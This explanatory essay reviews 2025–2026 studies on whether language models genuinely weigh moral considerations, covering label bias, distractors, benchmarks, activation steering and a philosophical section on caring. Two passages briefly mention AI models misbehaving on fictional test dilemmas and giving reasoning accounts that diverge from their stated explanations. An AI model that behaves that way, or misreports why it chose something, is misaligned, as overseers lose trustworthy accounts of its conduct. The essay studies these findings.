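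When the two cases were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model chose each about half the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. When they kept the original labels but swapped them, it strongly preferred "Case 1", whatever happened in that case. Earlier research had used such choices to calculate whether models would rather save, for example, passengers or pedestrians. Changing the labels to letters reversed almost all of these apparent preferences.

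A model that picks "(B)" regardless of who dies is not weighing lives, and the preferences calculated from its choices don't show how it values them. But a model can favor a label and still weigh moral considerations. Suppose a model is asked whether someone should keep a promise or stop to help a stranger. Its internal score for helping is 3 points higher than its score for keeping the promise if the stranger is having a heart attack, and 0.3 points higher if the stranger has a sprained ankle. It also adds 0.5 points to whichever option comes second, labeled "(B)". Swapping the options would change its advice about the ankle but not about the heart attack, so its advice would depend on the stranger's condition as well as the bias.

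Newer evidence suggests that formatting now matters less. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that superficial changes to everyday moral dilemmas reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. Verdicts also changed in 4–13% of cases when the dilemma stayed the same, so most of those reversals may be random variation. Telling the same story from a different point of view reversed 24.3% of verdicts.

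A response to point of view is less clearly a mistake. A listener may reasonably suspect that people who describe their own quarrels leave out unflattering details, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat the perspective as a clue about the social situation. But a model might instead just side with whoever is speaking. Comparing models' responses with people's responses to the same stories would help separate these explanations.

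Verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, especially those in which nobody was to blame. One would expect this pattern if models weighed considerations that were nearly balanced, but also if they predicted typical verdicts, because the people who wrote the training texts probably disagreed most about the same cases.

### A bad smell before the question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages or images before moral questions. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters each.

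In dilemmas where either choice broke a moral rule, the passages changed the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. On questions with an obviously better answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run driver, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the better action by an average of about 30 points.

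Emotion explains only part of that fall, because neutral passages lowered the probability too. No model's probability was more than about 9 points lower after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones. At least 20 of Llama's 30 points therefore came from adding any passage at all, which suggests that irrelevant text easily confuses this small model. Emotion clearly mattered in another test, in which Gemma 3 4B judged everyday actions described in a sentence or so. Unpleasant passages raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 53 points compared with neutral ones.

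These figures are changes in probability, so they do not show how many answers changed. If the probability of helping the victim falls from 95% to 75%, helping is still the model's most likely answer. GPT-4.1 was less affected than the small models, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to more powerful models.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering made little difference. Part of Qwen's written reasoning suggests why. After a passage about a messy roommate, it wrote, "so maybe the user is in a bad mood", and considered how this might influence the user's decision. The researchers had asked it to choose an action, but it seems to have partly predicted what a person in that situation would probably do. If the text reflects how the model reached its answer, prediction took the place of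 moral judgement in this case.

One example from a small model cannot show that such influences are common, and people may be susceptible to them too. In some psychology experiments, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, though critics question the experiments' validity. If the experiments are right, a person can weigh moral considerations and still be swayed by a smell, so a similar influence on a model does not show that the model doesn't weigh them.

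### When nobody points out what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested five abilities separately. They asked six models and a group of people to name the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a judgement, and say what further information they would want. Other people then compared two anonymous answers and chose the better one for each ability.

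The first experiment used 12 published cases. No model did worse than the human answers on any of the five points, and GPT-4o did better on four. But published cases may have been in the models' training data, and their writers have already removed most irrelevant details. In real life, someone who finds an injured person in the street has to recognise that the injury matters and the colour of the injured person's coat doesn't.

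For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did worse than the human answers at identifying what mattered. The researchers estimated a score $\beta$ for each system, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that an assessor prefers the system's answer to the human one is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

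Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 for identifying relevant features in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so the chance that an assessor would prefer its answer fell from about 53% to 41%. The chance fell from 54% to 47% for DeepSeek's model, and to 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had been level with people in the first experiment. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at judging how important the features were.

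These differences are moderate, and the human answers were better than typical ones because the researchers selected the best of several answers to each case. They did this in both experiments, so this selection does not explain why the models did worse relative to people on the new cases. The new cases differed from the published ones in several ways at once, so it is uncertain how much of the decline came from the irrelevant details and how much from the models' lack of familiarity with the cases.

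The assessors' judgements may also be a poor measure of moral skill. In the second experiment, they rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's. Perhaps philosophers are no better at such cases, or the assessors could not recognise a better answer.

Once they had identified the relevant features, all the models did about as well as people at explaining why those features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. So in 2025, several leading models were weakest at noticing what was relevant. A user who asks about the promise has usually already picked out what is relevant by mentioning only the brother, the stranger and the hospital.

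### Arguments from high principle

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg to test whether models have learned the language of moral argument without the reasoning. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and classified their reasons into six stages of moral development. Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and had other models classify more than 600 answers into these stages.

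| Stages | What the reasons appeal to | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment and self-interest | 1% | about 15% |
| 3–4 | Other people's expectations and social rules | 13% | about 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles, such as human rights | 86% | about 20% |

Each model's answers stayed at nearly the same stage of moral reasoning across all the dilemmas. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to justify lower-stage choices with high-stage arguments. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that models learned to sound morally mature during post-training, when human or AI raters rewarded such answers.

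The high stages themselves are weak evidence for this. Kohlberg's theory is contested, and it describes how children's reasoning changes as they grow up. There is no reason to expect a model that learned from adults' writing, including books on ethics, to pass through the same stages or end up where most adults do. Raters may also have rewarded the kind of language that Kohlberg's system ranks highest during training, in which case a high score shows little more than that the training worked. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation may be circular in this way.

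A uniform style also does not show that reasoning is absent. A moral philosopher would probably appeal to general principles in all six dilemmas and still think carefully about each one. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system that gives identical outputs to different inputs is not reasoning about those inputs, but their models' answers were at the same stage, not identical.

A mismatch between argument and choice would be better evidence, because the judgement would not fit the weighing. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can make the same choice for very different reasons. A person might refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for the chemist's rights. It is therefore hard to assign a stage to a choice alone, and some of the mismatches may come from how the choices were classified. Across all the models, arguments and choices were fairly strongly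 associated, and the largest reasoning models showed the smallest gaps between them.

The study does support the more limited conclusion that appeals to rights and principles are little evidence of how carefully a model considered the case, because models of very different sizes made them in almost every answer.

### A list of considerations

A fairer test of reasoning might compare what a model writes with what experts would want it to cover. For MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote criteria for what a response to each case should cover. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the benchmark as a test of how models reason about moral problems, unlike tests that focus on outcomes. Strong models met only about 60–75% of the criteria. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's MINT Lab, models averaged 77.5% on avoiding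 harm but only 41.5% on the logic of their reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores underestimate the models. A good answer to a dilemma doesn't mention every relevant point, so leaving one out does not show that the model failed to recognise it. They therefore asked models to write a list of criteria, as the philosophers had done. Another model then judged whether each list included each of the philosophers' points. The table gives the results for 100 dilemmas.

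| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have learned most of the considerations that matter. This is plausible, since people discuss promises, harm and honesty throughout the training data. But the models' similar scores are also a reason to doubt the test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers were much worse.

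One possible explanation is that the test is too easy. Each model had to write at least 20 criteria, and a general one such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could match many of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar do not report how a list would score by chance. They could estimate this by comparing a model's list for one dilemma with the philosophers' criteria for another. If a list about a broken promise matched 60% of the points about a disputed research paper, a score of 86% would be much less impressive.

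Their results show that the measured overlap depends heavily on what counts as a match. In a separate comparison across 500 dilemmas, they used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning and found close matches in the models' lists for only 53.5% of the philosophers' points. That measure can miss two criteria that make the same point in different words, so it probably understates the overlap. The true figure may lie between the two.

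Zhu and Lazar also judged 44% of the philosophers' criteria too specific. The philosophers were supposed to list points that most good answers would include, but one criterion required the answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with "an unclear path forward". The revised criterion requires only that the answer address the practical implications of declining medication. After Zhu and Lazar used AI models to rewrite all such criteria, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

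The original criterion seems too narrow. But broader criteria are easier to meet, so scores were likely to rise whether or not the models reason well. Rewriting the criteria also brought the models' scores closer together, which makes the benchmark less useful for telling strong reasoning from weak.

Listing considerations does not show that a model can weigh them. A person could write "the stranger may be badly hurt" and "the brother is relying on the promise" without knowing which matters more. An answer can also meet a criterion about weighing if it includes a sentence comparing the two, even if the comparison did not influence the advice. Zhu and Lazar think their results support the claim that models can weigh considerations, but they accept that their method cannot fully test whether a recommendation fits the weighing, or show whether models reach their judgements for the right sort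 of reasons.

Lazar also co-authored Kilov and colleagues' more pessimistic study, whose results are compatible with MoReBench's. The MoReBench dilemmas are carefully written, like the published cases on which models did well. Models may identify what matters in a clearly described dilemma but miss it in a story full of irrelevant details.

### Changing what is at stake

Weighing is easier to detect when researchers change how much is at stake. If the stranger has a paper cut instead of a deep wound, keeping the promise should take priority. MINT Lab summarises two studies that made similar changes.

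Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. When truth conflicted with loyalty, the models chose truth 93.48% of the time, and their preferences hardly changed when the researchers specified bad consequences. This looks more like a fixed ranking of values than weighing. However, a model that weighs considerations could give the same answer if it judged the consequences too minor to outweigh the value it preferred.

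Samway and colleagues studied the reasons that more than 50 models gave in 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which saving some people means letting others die. When the groups were equal in size, more capable models relied more on duties and rules. When one group was larger, they relied more on consequences. MINT Lab interprets this as better rationalisation rather than deeper understanding. But a person who weighed both duties and consequences might well show the same pattern, because the number of lives can affect the choice only when the groups differ in size.

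Samway and colleagues also found that models appealed more to duties in their chains of thought and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. At least one account is therefore probably incomplete, so neither is reliable evidence of what the model weighed.

### Moral concepts among the activations

Examining models' internal activations could show whether moral considerations influence their answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human morality has several partly separate bases. For each concern, the researchers averaged a model's activations over scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. This gave them a direction in the model's activations, like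 those found for other concepts.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five directions distinguished relevant posts from irrelevant ones in all seven base models, so pretraining alone had produced some representation of these concerns. Post-training strengthened some of these representations and weakened others. For example, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Some of the separations may be weak, since the researchers report only that each direction would rank a relevant post above an irrelevant one more than 55% of the time, and chance is 50%.

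The directions also affected what the models wrote. Yu and colleagues tested five concerns in each of 14 models. In 68 of the 70 combinations, strengthening or weakening a direction changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the adjustment. A few narrower features had similar effects. In one model, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress.

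This is some evidence that the moral words in a model's answers reflect something inside the model. But the questionnaire measured how strongly a model endorsed each concern, not how it resolved conflicts between them. MINT Lab describes a study by Nunes and colleagues in which GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers to such questionnaires explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17–38% for people. Changing a model's questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on its advice.

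Yu and colleagues did not test conflicts such as the one between the injury and the promise. If a model weighs the two, strengthening the activations that represent the promise should increase how serious the injury must be to outweigh it.

Changing a model's training gives another kind of evidence about what causes its behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training was about other people's choices. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits.

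Practice in giving ethical advice changed the models' conduct, which suggests that they learned more than which phrases belong in such advice. Advice and conduct seem to depend partly on the same thing inside the model. This could be an ability to recognise and weigh moral reasons. It could also be something simpler, such as a general tendency to act like a well-behaved character, which would reduce misbehaviour even if the model weighed no reasons.

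### Whether weighing requires caring

If experiments eventually showed that the injury and the promise both influence a model's advice in proportion to their importance, some people would still deny that the model weighs them, because they think neither the stranger nor the brother matters to it. On this view, a consideration has weight only for someone who cares about it or accepts it as a reason. A person with no concern for others could learn which injuries people regard as serious and give sensible advice, but would be reporting how other people weigh things, much as a colour-blind person can report that ripe tomatoes are red.

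Boghossian requires that a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion. A similar requirement for moral reasoning is that an adviser take a stranger's need to be a reason to help. A number inside a network that raises the probability of "help" doesn't obviously meet that requirement.

One answer is that even the indifferent adviser has to weigh considerations. No list could cover every combination of injury and promise, so to predict what caring people would say about a new case, the adviser must work out how the two compare by those people's standards. Similarly, a judge who thinks the sentencing rules are too harsh must still weigh the seriousness of the crime against the defendant's remorse when applying them, without endorsing the importance the rules give to each.

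People can also respond to moral reasons they do not endorse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he can't bring himself to turn Jim in. Many readers think Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, even though Huck regards his conduct as a failure.

These examples show that weighing doesn't require endorsement, but they only partly answer the point about caring. Huck cares about Jim, and the judge presumably cares about doing the job properly, so neither example shows that something that cares about nothing could weigh reasons.

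How far researchers can investigate whether models care about others depends on what caring is. If caring requires feelings, studying a model's advice can't settle the question. If it is a lasting tendency to notice what affects others and act on it, researchers can test for its effects. A person who cares about a stranger will notice blood on a sleeve without being told, and will try harder when the stranger's welfare is at stake. The results so far give little sign of this in models. Several of the models Kilov and colleagues tested missed relevant facts that nobody had highlighted, and the models Zhou and Ackerman tested did not write better entries when an outcome they preferred depended on winning.

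Haas and colleagues' definition of competence requires only that the relevant considerations produce the output, not that the system care about them. May doubts that current systems meet even this standard but thinks future ones might. If one did, its advice about the promise would depend on how badly the stranger was hurt and how much the brother needed help. People who think weighing requires caring could accept this and still say that only the user weighs anything.
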